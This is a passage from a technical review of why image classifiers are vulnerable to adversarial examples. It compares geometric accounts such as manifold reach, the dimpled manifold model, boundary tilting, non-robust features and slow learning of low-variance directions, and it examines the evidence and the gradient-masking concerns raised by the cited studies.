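The curvature of a curve at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A straight line has curvature 0, and a circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5. The reach of a surface is never larger than its smallest radius of curvature, or than half the gap where the surface doubles back on itself, as at a hairpin bend. The separation between two classes is the shortest distance between their surfaces. Half of that distance, written h below, is the limit on the attack size that a classifier can withstand everywhere on the data.

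If one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a concentric circle of radius 1.1, each circle has a large reach on its own (1 and 1.1), but the circles are only 0.1 apart, so h = 0.05. The best boundary is the circle of radius 1.05 halfway between them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how many segments a ReLU network's decision boundary needs to fit between two concentric circles of radius a and b, where a < b. The boundary consists of straight segments because the network computes a linear function on each of many regions of the plane. A segment that fits between the circles covers an angle of at most 2·arccos(a/b) around the centre, so a closed boundary around the inner circle has at least π/arccos(a/b) segments. To withstand perturbations of length ε, the boundary must fit into the narrower gap between radius a +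 ε and radius b − ε.

| Circle radii | Segments for clean data only | Segments for ε = 0.8h | Segments for ε = 0.98h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 and 1.1 | 8 | 17 | 51 |

A network can therefore be large enough to separate the data perfectly and still be too small to do so robustly.

The number of linear regions needed can grow exponentially with dimension. If the decision boundary between concentric spheres of radii 1 and 3 must stay within 0.1 of the sphere halfway between them, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's lower bound on the number of linear regions is about 7 in two dimensions and more than ten million in 20. The spheres have codimension 1 in both cases, so the growth comes from their intrinsic dimension.

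A simple boundary can sometimes separate classes that lie on a complicated data surface. The curves y = 1 + 0.5·sin(20x) and y = −1 − 0.5·sin(20x) have a curvature of 200 at their peaks, so the reach of each is at most 0.005, but the straight line y = 0 separates them with a margin of 0.5 on either side. A flat sheet has no curvature, but if its classes are arranged like the squares of a chessboard, the boundary must follow the edge of every square.

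Cloninger and Klock (2020) make the same distinction in *A deep network construction that adapts to intrinsic dimensionality beyond the domain*, using the example of a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. The sheet is two-dimensional, but a function on it may depend only on the position along a single curve, which makes it simpler than a function that depends on both dimensions.

Their main result concerns functions of the form f(x) = g(P(x)), which ignore the off-manifold directions, within a tube around the surface that is narrower than the surface's reach. If g has a bounded rate of change and the surface has intrinsic dimension s, a ReLU network can approximate f to within η using about η^(−s) · d log d weights, up to logarithmic factors in η. Approximating g on the surface alone takes a network of similar size, so a network that also ignores every off-manifold direction need not be much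 larger. But the result shows only that such a network exists, and training may not find it.

### Classifying a tube around the surface

An attacker who can move any data point by up to ε can reach every point within ε of the surface. This region, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call a tube, has as many dimensions as the input, even if the surface has fewer. A classifier is robust to attacks of size ε if it labels the whole tube correctly, which is possible whenever ε is less than h.

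A small reach is not an obstacle in itself. The centre of a circle, for example, is equally far from every point on the circle, but all those points have the same label. The reach matters for the stricter condition f(x) = f(P(x)), which needs a unique nearest point P(x).

Suppose the training examples are dense enough that every point of the surface has an example of its own class within distance r. A point in the tube is then at most ε + r from an example of its own class, and at least 2h − ε from any other class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is therefore correct on the whole tube if

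r ≤ 2(h − ε).

Adversarial training has a weaker guarantee than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model it as a learner that is certain to be right only within distance h of each training example. Every point of the tube must then lie within h of an example, which requires r ≤ h − ε, half the spacing that is enough for nearest neighbours. Halving the spacing on an s-dimensional surface takes about 2^s times as many examples. For two parallel flat surfaces with h = 1, the exact factor is 2^s/(1 + ε)^(s/2). With s = 20 and ε = 0.5, the learner needs about 18,000 times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier.

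The codimension means that even more balls are needed to cover the tube when the balls are only as wide as the tube. For a flat surface of codimension 500 and a tube of radius 1, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.9986 away from the surface, because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the edge. A ball of radius 1 around a training example contains a point at that distance only if the example lies within about 0.05 of the point's projection onto the surface.

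In general, N training examples cover at most a fraction of about

(2π/ℓ)^(s/2) · ε^s · N / (s-dimensional volume of the surface)

of the tube. The number of balls that would cover the whole tube grows at least like ℓ^(s/2), so with s = 20, doubling the codimension multiplies this bound by about 1,000. By contrast, the number of examples that cover the surface itself does not depend on the codimension.

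This argument does not prove that adversarial training fails, because it allows the network to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, while real networks extrapolate. For example, a flat boundary halfway between two parallel planes classifies the whole tube correctly, and a network could learn it from a few examples.

### Circles and planes with added dimensions

To find out how networks extrapolate, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained them on two 20 × 20 squares in parallel planes 2 units apart, with 225 training examples on each. At codimension 500, balls of radius 1 around these examples would cover less than 1% of the tube around the squares. After adversarial training with perturbations of length 1, shorter attacks still succeeded, and the attacks became shorter as the codimension grew. Increasing the total number of examples from 450 to 1,682 and then to 6,498 helped, particularly in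 low codimension. But even with 6,498 examples, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

This dataset favours a nearest-neighbour classifier. Both squares carry the same grid of examples, so the classifier's boundary is exactly the plane halfway between them. The classifier also ignores zero-variance directions, because a step in such a direction adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example.

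Networks were trained in the ordinary way on two circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random examples on each. Averaged over 20 training runs, robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose. The circles stayed the same size and distance apart throughout, so neither curvature nor separation can explain the fall. Because all the added coordinates were zero, weights left over from initialisation could explain it.

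They also measured the angle between each adversarial perturbation and the space of off-manifold directions. The table compares their results with the share expected for random perturbations.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the off-manifold directions | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly favour off-manifold directions at low codimension, but the 93% at codimension 500 is not evidence of such a preference, because almost any direction there is off the manifold. The off-manifold directions of a circle also include the radial one, which leads straight to the other class, so some of these perturbations may have moved the point towards the other circle.

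On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. However, those perturbations were designed to attack the network. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack against nearest neighbours, it fooled that classifier but not the network.

The best boundary also depends on the norm. For concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3, the best boundary against ℓ2 attacks is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. The best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks has a different shape, and in 100 dimensions it passes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.26 of the inner sphere. This distance shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows. A network that withstands ℓ∞ attacks as well as possible can therefore be quite weak against ℓ2 attacks, even when the data has no spare directions.

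### The dimpled manifold model

The theory of tubes describes the boundary a classifier would need. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose an account of the boundary that ordinary training produces.

They assume that images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. The boundary affects the training loss only through its position relative to the training images, so the network can use directions that point off this surface to make those images easier to classify.

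In a simple example, the surface is a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with red and blue examples scattered over it. Before training, the boundary has a random orientation. Where it passes above the sheet, examples of one colour, say red, are on the wrong side, and each update pulls the boundary down towards them. The blue examples there are already on the right side and exert little pull. Where the boundary passes below the sheet, blue examples pull it up. The boundary therefore approaches the sheet from both sides, which Shamir and colleagues call clinging.

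Clinging is typically fast. A slower phase called dimpling follows, in which the boundary bends slightly below the red examples and slightly above the blue ones. If the output changes quickly in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough to classify every example, and the boundary does not need to turn sharply between neighbouring examples of different colours. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop large off-manifold gradients because these gradients make training easier in this way. A short vertical step through the bottom of a dimple then produces an adversarial example. Because the step is perpendicular to the direction of the other class, it looks like noise rather than an object of that class.

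The running example from the first section gives the depth of a dimple. Replace the term w·x by any function g(x) of the data coordinate, so that f(x, y) = g(x) + v·y. The boundary is then at distance

|g(x)| / ‖v‖

from the data at x. With ‖v‖ = 3 and outputs between −1 and 1, no dimple is deeper than 1/3.

This formula suggests a simpler explanation for the same shape. In zero-variance directions, v can be large just because it was initialized large. In that case, the outputs on the data shrink from their random initial values towards zero during clinging, then grow again with the correct signs during dimpling.

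### Tests on flat data and on images

Shamir and colleagues tested the model on points along a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. They used a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden neurons and fixed random output weights. In both cases the boundary came very close to the data in the first few epochs and then formed dimples.

These experiments show that dimpled boundaries occur, but not that training must produce them. In very similar experiments by Melamed and colleagues, smaller starting weights or weight decay prevented them. Shamir and colleagues also used weight decay, but so weakly that halving a frozen weight takes about 3,500 steps. Their synthetic surfaces are flat, so the experiments on them do not test how curvature affects clinging.

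The first experiment on images measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated but fell no further. This fits the two phases, although the distance was already quite small at the start, and distance alone does not show whether the boundary runs parallel to the data surface.

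They then compared attacks along and off the surface. To estimate the surface, they trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Small changes to these numbers move the reconstructed image along the estimated surface, which gives the on-manifold directions around that image. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of successful attacks. Its last row is calculated for a classifier whose gradient has no preferred direction. For such a classifier, a successful attack restricted to s of the d input directions must be about √(d/s) times as long as an unrestricted one.

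| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder dimensions / input coordinates | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| On-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold size ÷ unrestricted size | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected ratio without a preferred direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

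Off-manifold attacks are almost as short as unrestricted ones, so these networks do not ignore the directions that the autoencoder leaves out. According to the dimpled model, training also makes the gradient point away from the surface. But CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where on-manifold attacks are longer than they would be if the gradient had no preferred direction. On MNIST and ImageNet they are shorter, so the gradient leans slightly towards the surface.

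The direction of the unrestricted perturbations supports the same conclusion. On average, they were 3.68 times as long as their on-manifold part on MNIST, 5.59 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times on ImageNet. The expected ratios were again 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already separate its digits well, but that would not explain why the ImageNet ratio is also lower than expected.

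The on-manifold part accounted for 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the networks' scores. These percentages are roughly its share of the perturbation's squared length, as expected from any attack that follows the gradient, so they are not separate evidence that networks rely on off-manifold directions.

The autoencoders' reconstruction errors are also large compared with the attacks. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, which is 2 to 260 times the size of the unrestricted attack. The paper also gives mean squared errors, which imply distances 10 to 14 times smaller, but even those would exceed the attack size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An image's own fine detail can therefore count as off-manifold in this experiment, and some of that detail may help predict the label.

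### Adversarial training and mislabelled images

Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain why adversarial training makes networks more robust but often less accurate. In their account, the training deepens the dimples, so an attacker needs a longer step. The boundary must then turn more sharply between examples of different classes and may miss small groups of images.

The other is a surprising experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, described here for two classes, cats and guacamole. They altered each cat image until a trained network classified it as guacamole, and each guacamole image until the network classified it as a cat. They then trained a new network on only the altered images, with the cats labeled as guacamole and the guacamole labeled as cats. The new network still classified a good share of unaltered test images correctly.

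In the dimpled picture, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, which puts it ε below the boundary, with the label "guacamole". If the new network's boundary passes ε above these altered cats, it is in the same place as the first boundary, and unaltered cats are again on the cat side. They are on that side only if the new boundary stays within 2ε of the altered cats, and the model includes this condition as an assumption, without a derivation.

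The altered images also vary in the direction of the attack, and that variation predicts their labels. The attack has therefore made an off-manifold direction predictive, much as cluster shifts do in the theory of Haldar and colleagues. A network trained on these images can learn the direction from the data, whatever its initial weights.

Shamir and colleagues describe transfer as the main open problem for their model, because perturbations made for one network often fool another with a different architecture and different starting weights. Weights left over from random initialization cannot explain this on their own, since two independent random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Where attacks transfer, the networks have probably learned some of the same sensitivity from the data.

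### Measuring the boundary around images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made more direct measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two architectures, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The search is approximate, so the true distances to the decision boundary may be shorter.

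With ordinary training, a step of ℓ2 length 0.25 was enough to fool the network on 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. A step of 0.5 was enough for every image along each of the first ten directions. With adversarial training, a step of 0.5 fooled the network on only 28 images along the first direction and 4 along the tenth.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly over all 50 directions, and it usually stayed small in the directions between them too. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions around an image, rather than lying at isolated points or in narrow spikes.

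This supports the part of the dimpled model in which the boundary lies close to the data, but the number of directions is hard to explain with that model. If one direction leads straight to a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary, so a flat boundary can account for only one of a set of perpendicular directions. With ten classes, nine boundaries separate an image from the other classes, so nearly flat boundaries could account for about nine directions. Finding 50 implies that the boundary bends considerably around each image, whereas the dimpled model has one gently undulating sheet for each pair of classes.

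The curvature measurements also conflict with the model's account of adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues calculated the curvature of the boundary around 50 images, in ten directions per image. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images, as the dimpled model predicts, but also made it flatter, both near the images and along paths between test images. Deeper dimples with sharper turns should have made the boundary more curved, at least somewhere. However, the measurements covered only a small number of boundary points, so they could have missed sharp turns elsewhere.

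Paiton and colleagues did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions, so their results cannot show whether the boundary runs along the data surface. Repeating the search within each group of directions would test this, but it would again require a good estimate of the surface.

### Smoothness of hidden representations

Other studies look at the data surface inside the network. Each hidden layer turns an image into a list of neuron activities, and the activities for all images form a new surface. If the n-th largest variance in a PCA of these activities falls like n^(−α), a larger α means that broad features account for more of the variation and fine detail for less. Researchers treat a larger α as a sign of a smoother surface.

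Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, measured this exponent in eight-layer networks trained on MNIST. Each layer had 200 neurons and learned from its own classification error, without an error signal from later layers. Deeper layers had larger exponents and withstood perturbations better. As the Gaussian noise added to a layer's input grew stronger, the exponent and the accuracy fell together, and their relation was almost exactly linear in the first three layers (R² above 0.99).

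This correlation is weak evidence that smoothness protects a network. Random noise lowers the exponent by adding variance in every direction, and it also makes images harder to classify, so both quantities would fall as the noise grew even if neither affected the other. Under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, the relation was no longer monotonic. Jiang and colleagues say their study does not identify a precise mechanism.

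Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry directly. They trained the hidden layers one at a time, with a loss that combines classification error and

|D_between / D_within − α|,

where D_between and D_within are the total squared distances between the activities of images from different classes and from the same class. Here α is a target ratio, typically slightly above 1. On MNIST and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons reached accuracy similar to that of ordinary training. They were more robust to Gaussian noise and to the fast gradient sign method, and their variances fell more steeply beyond the leading components.

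Because Ren and colleagues intervened on the geometry, their result is stronger evidence than a correlation. It is still unclear whether the geometry caused the improvement, because the comparison network also had all its layers trained together. The main experiments use only a single-step attack, which can make a network look more robust than it is, particularly if its neurons saturate and their gradients become very small. Stronger, multi-step attacks would be a better test.

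Neither study measures where the decision boundary lies, so neither supports or contradicts the dimpled picture. Smoothness measured on clean images, like test accuracy, does not depend on the weights for zero-variance directions. A network could therefore have a very smooth hidden representation of its data and still respond strongly to a small step off the data surface.

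## Directions with little variation that still predict the label

Some of the fine detail in photographs varies little but helps predict the label, so a network that ignored it would lose accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether networks rely on such detail too much or too little.

### Tilting the decision boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary extends beyond the data surface and lies close to it. They analyze linear classifiers, using as a reference the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average is closer. Its boundary therefore crosses the line between the two class averages at a right angle, halfway between them.

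Let D be the distance between the class averages, and δ the angle between another linear classifier's weight vector and that of the reference. If the other boundary also passes through the halfway point, its distance from each class average is

(D/2) · cos δ.

At δ = 83°, that is about an eighth of the reference classifier's distance.

Such a tilt can cost almost no accuracy. If the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data never vary, every example's score is multiplied by the same positive number, and no example changes class at any angle below 90°. For Gaussian data, the share of examples that change class when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

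(1/π) · [arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)],

where r is the standard deviation in the new direction divided by that in the original one. With r = 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes the class of only 0.2% of examples, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the data. In the running example, the weights of length 1 and 3 give a tilt of 71.6°, whose cosine is the shortest attack distance of 0.316.

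Tanay and Griffin judge a boundary's tilt by comparing it with that of the most accurate linear classifier. Tilting up to that angle makes the classifier more vulnerable but can reduce its error rate. Tilting further brings no benefit, because a less tilted boundary is at least as accurate. Some tilt is therefore necessary for the best accuracy when a low-variance direction predicts the label, whereas any tilt in a zero-variance direction is excessive.

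Their main experiment separated handwritten 3s from 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin. The boundary's tilt was 4° with the strongest penalty on large weights and reached 83° with weak penalties. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted first towards high-variance directions, which reduced test error, and then towards low-variance ones. By then the training error was close to zero and the test error was rising, so most of the extra tilt was overfitting.

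The SVM's weight vector never tilted towards directions in which the images did not vary at all. Unlike a neural network's weights, it is a combination of training examples and contains nothing left over from a random start. In another test, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side. The ℓ2 attack size needed to fool the SVM on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side length, so the typical change per pixel stayed about the same. By contrast, copying pixels made a fixed change per pixel more effective against the convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

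They suggest that deep networks are also vulnerable because overfitting causes tilt. If so, suitable regularisation could remove the vulnerability without lowering test accuracy.

### Features that are useful but not robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, conclude instead that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that generalise well. The paper defines a feature as any function φ of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive. It is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by perturbing each input within the allowed size.

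A low-variance predictive direction is the simplest example of a non-robust feature. Suppose a coordinate z equals 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, plus noise with standard deviation 0.005. Scaled to unit variance, z has a usefulness of 0.89, and an attack of size 0.02 along z reduces this to −0.89. If all the values of z were 100 times larger, its usefulness would still be 0.89, but the same attack would only reduce it to 0.88. Training for accuracy rewards usefulness at any scale, but robustness depends on scale. Other non-robust features are nonlinear and may change quickly along high-variance directions, so non-robust features and low-variance predictive directions overlap but are not the same.

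To test whether such features cause vulnerability, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Anything left from the unrelated image had no connection with that label, so the features that predicted the label were mainly those the robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and substantial robustness on unmodified test images. When they built the images with an ordinarily trained network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

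*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that the networks trained without the features were also less accurate on natural images. One would expect this trade-off if at least some of the discarded directions helped to predict the label.

The experiment with deliberately mislabelled images, which Shamir and colleagues tried to explain with dimples, tests the opposite case. Ilyas and colleagues ran it in two versions. One assigned the new labels at random, so robust features had almost no correlation with them. The other replaced each class with a fixed different class, so relying on robust features would give the wrong answer on test images. Networks trained on these images still succeeded on ordinary test images, which suggests that the perturbations contained patterns that also predict labels in ordinary images.

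In the running example, frozen weights alone would not produce this result. The fixed swap gives examples near x = 1 the label −1, and the perturbation gives their spare coordinates values that predict this new label. A max-margin linear classifier trained on these examples would learn a negative weight on x. The spare coordinates are zero on unaltered test examples, so its output would depend only on x and it would misclassify every one.

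This is good evidence against overfitting or leftover weights being the only cause of adversarial examples, but either could still be one of several causes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Sensitivity left over from initialisation would fit that description.

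Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features transfer poorly to methods that learn without labels, such as contrastive learning and diffusion models. They describe these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits what we can learn from them about images in general, but it doesn't undermine the explanation for ordinary classifiers, which only need to predict labels. They also found that encoders trained without labels on robust features were still largely non-robust under a strong attack, so removing non-robust features is not always enough to make a model robust.

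### When classes overlap in the high-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that the network may use low-variance directions too little, rather than too much as in the accounts so far. They redefine on-manifold directions as those with high variance and off-manifold directions as those with low variance, whether or not they help to predict the label.

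Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Whether an animal has a beak varies much less, but it settles the remaining cases. A classifier that has learned mostly from wing length may give the beak just enough weight to get every training example right. Its decision boundary then passes very close to some of the animals.

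In the mathematical version, each of the s on-manifold coordinates is uniform between −k and b − k for one class, and between −(b − k) and k for the other. Both classes occur between −k and k, so the share of examples in the region of overlap is

ν = (2k/b)^s.

Haldar and colleagues give (k/b)^s, but the overlapping interval is 2k wide. The off-manifold coordinates have a small standard deviation σ⊥ within each class, and the classes do not overlap in these coordinates. The on-manifold standard deviation is σ∥.

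They analyse logistic regression and two-layer linear networks trained by gradient descent. The on-manifold directions limit the step size to about 1/σ∥². Since weights converge more slowly in low-variance directions, the number of steps for the off-manifold weights is of order

(σ∥/σ⊥)² · log(initial error / tolerated error).

This factor does not apply to on-manifold weights. If the standard deviation is 100 times smaller off the manifold than on it, the factor is 10,000, so the off-manifold weights need about a million steps if the on-manifold weights need 100.

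This delay can be hard to see in the training loss. A classifier that uses only the on-manifold coordinates can reduce the loss to a level proportional to ν·log 2, and reducing it further requires the off-manifold coordinates. If half of each coordinate's range is shared and s = 13, ν is about 0.0001, so the loss can look negligible before the network has learned anything from the low-variance directions. If ν = 0, the on-manifold coordinates are sufficient and there is no slow phase.

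The theorem presents (σ∥/σ⊥)² as a factor in the number of steps that training needs, but the proof only shows that this many steps are enough. The theorem also measures σ⊥ within each class, which gives the wrong answer for the beak. All birds have a beak and no insects do, so σ⊥ = 0 and the formula gives an infinite training time. But gradient descent does learn the beak's weight, because the gradient for that weight includes the difference between the class averages. Learning is slow only if that difference is also small compared with the spread in wing length.

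### Why full use of a low-variance direction can reduce robustness

A small calculation shows what complete convergence would achieve. Let x be uniform on [−1, 9] in class +1 and on [−9, 1] in class −1. Let a second coordinate z be 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1. The table gives accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack of 0.05 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x only | 90% | 89.5% | 85% |
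| Linear, weights 1 on x and 10.5 on z | 100% | 95% | 48% |
| Linear with maximum margin (uses z only) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Upper limit for any classifier with no errors on clean data | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The classifier in the second row separates the classes but has not reached the maximum margin. Training it until it does would protect it against attacks of size 0.05 but remove all protection against attacks of size 0.5, because the maximum-margin boundary is only 0.1 from every example. Linear theory therefore supports the claim of Haldar and colleagues only for attacks smaller than half the gap between the classes in the low-variance direction.

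A nonlinear network can do better by using z where the classes overlap and x elsewhere. Plots by Haldar and colleagues show a network's boundary moving towards a more robust shape during long training on two-dimensional data, after accuracy has already reached 100%. Their theorems do not cover this case. But no classifier can protect an example against an attack that reaches a correctly classified example of the other class, which explains the 75% limit. Ignoring z protects more examples against the larger attack but lowers clean accuracy by ten points.

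Haldar and colleagues recommend second-order optimisers, which remove the delay by adjusting the step in each direction to the curvature of the loss. For a linear model, this is like rescaling the inputs so that all directions have similar variance. Tanay and Griffin had already scaled every principal component of their 3s and 7s to equal variance. The SVM then had a test error of only 1.5%, but its boundary was tilted by essentially 90°, and perturbations of order 10⁻¹⁸ changed its classifications. The rescaling had magnified rounding errors in components that should have had no variance. Tanay and Griffin note that a minimum-variance threshold would avoid this extreme case, but scaling each pixel separately also gave a tilt of about 86°.

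The comparison isn't exact, because their SVM also penalised large weights in the rescaled coordinates. If a loss has a single best set of weights, a second-order method reaches the same weights faster. But when a linear model can separate the classes, training with the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights, and rescaling can change the direction in which they grow. A second-order method could then rely too heavily on low-variance directions.

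### Robustness after very long training

To test their account, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on unperturbed images for far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they compared Adam, a first-order optimiser, with Adam combined with K-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer. They ran each version ten times for 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they used Adam alone, for 4,000 epochs, because they had only one graphics processor.

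The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, and test accuracy hardly changed after that. Measured robust accuracy kept rising, and did so faster with K-FAC. The table shows the highest robust accuracies claimed, all against ℓ∞ attacks, with the figures cited for comparison.

| Dataset and optimiser | Attack size | Claimed robust accuracy | Figures cited from other work |
|---|---|---|---|
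| MNIST, Adam with K-FAC | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% with ordinary training |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam with K-FAC | 0.3 | about 40% | none |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% with ordinary training, 47% with adversarial training |

Robustness did not improve at all with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of each batch. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the kind of boundary that training favours. Earlier theory links batch normalisation to boundaries with a uniform margin, which lie at a similar distance from every example, rather than boundaries that maximise the distance to the nearest example.

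If these values are correct, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can beat adversarial training without using any adversarial examples. The attack used to test this was weak, and a claim this surprising needs support from a strong attack.

The attack used projected gradient descent with one start and steps of 2/255. It ran for 38 steps on MNIST and only 4 on CIFAR-10, just enough to reach the edge of the allowed region if every step went the same way. If a pixel's gradient changed sign along the way, the attack could not use the full perturbation on that pixel.

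A more serious concern is that the attack follows the gradient of a loss that is already almost zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient is harmless until rounding errors affect it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its score exceeds the others by about 17. The gradient then loses the part that would lower that score. Once the gap reaches around 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. Long training on the cross-entropy loss, the many-class version of the logistic loss, keeps widening these gaps.

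Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) lists vanishing gradients among its causes and notes that a defence can pass the usual checks for masking and still suffer from it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that kept about 80–90% accuracy under a standard projected gradient attack, although other attacks could break them completely. A different network design caused the masking there, but the case shows that a high score against this attack is weak evidence of robustness.

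Masking could also explain the pattern of results, because robust accuracy would appear to rise during training as the scores grew. K-FAC could speed this up, because it divides a tiny gradient by a tiny curvature. Batch normalisation could prevent it by stopping earlier layers from raising the scores just by enlarging their weights. Haldar and colleagues do not report the size of the scores, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

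A simple check is to divide all of a network's scores by 100 before computing the attack's loss, which leaves every answer unchanged but restores a usable gradient. A more thorough test is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that uses no gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses it as the reference when looking for masking. Nobody appears to have published results for these networks under AutoAttack or any other stronger attack, so the 80%, 40% and 60% figures remain unconfirmed.

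Work on other networks makes a smaller effect plausible. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that networks can become robust long after they fit their training data, and calls this delayed robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack to confirm a late rise in robustness, including in a network trained on MNIST. But their MNIST attack had size 0.03, a tenth of the size used for the 80% claim.

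Delayed robustness also has explanations that do not involve low-variance directions. In the 2024 study, the borders between a network's linear regions moved away from the training examples late in training. Fahradyan and colleagues link this movement to a few extremely large activations. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero reduced the share of answers that survived an attack from 40% to 22%, while zeroing four random ones made little difference. Zeroing the largest four also reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 72% to 59%, so the damage was not specific to robustness. *GrokAlign* (2025) attributes delayed robustness to limits on the size of the network's input gradients.

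### Telling the two diagnoses apart

The frozen-weight account says that networks never unlearn useless directions, while Haldar and colleagues say that networks learn useful directions too slowly. In linear regression, both follow from the exponential convergence described earlier, in which a weight u approaches its best value β:

u(t) = β + (u(0) − β) · e^(−σ²t).

A useless direction has β = 0, and the problem is a large starting weight u(0). If a direction is useful but the model has barely learned it, β is large and u(t) is still close to its small starting value. The table compares the two cases for σ = 0.01.

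| Direction | Start | t = 1,000 | t = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, β = 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0007 |
| Useful, β = 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.993 |

At t = 1,000 the weights are almost equal, so a single measurement of the normal derivative cannot distinguish the two cases. Confirming that longer or second-order training improves robustness would not distinguish them either, because faster convergence also removes leftover weights in directions where the data vary slightly.

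Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training works by adding variance in the low-variance directions, so that the network learns to use them sooner. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures the opposite, that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt towards those directions. It supports this with the finding that training against stronger attacks left adversarial examples closer to their projections onto the estimated image surface. This suggests that robust networks depend less on low-variance directions, but the result depends on how accurately the surface was estimated.

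A more direct test would track the low-variance part of the input gradient over a long run of ordinary training in several networks with different random initialisations. If the networks are slowly learning useful directions, this part should grow and become similar across networks, and removing these directions from test images should lower accuracy more as training continues. If the sensitivity is left over from initialisation, this part should shrink or stay the same size and point in unrelated directions in different networks, and removing these directions should not affect accuracy.

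## When networks learn to depend on only a few directions

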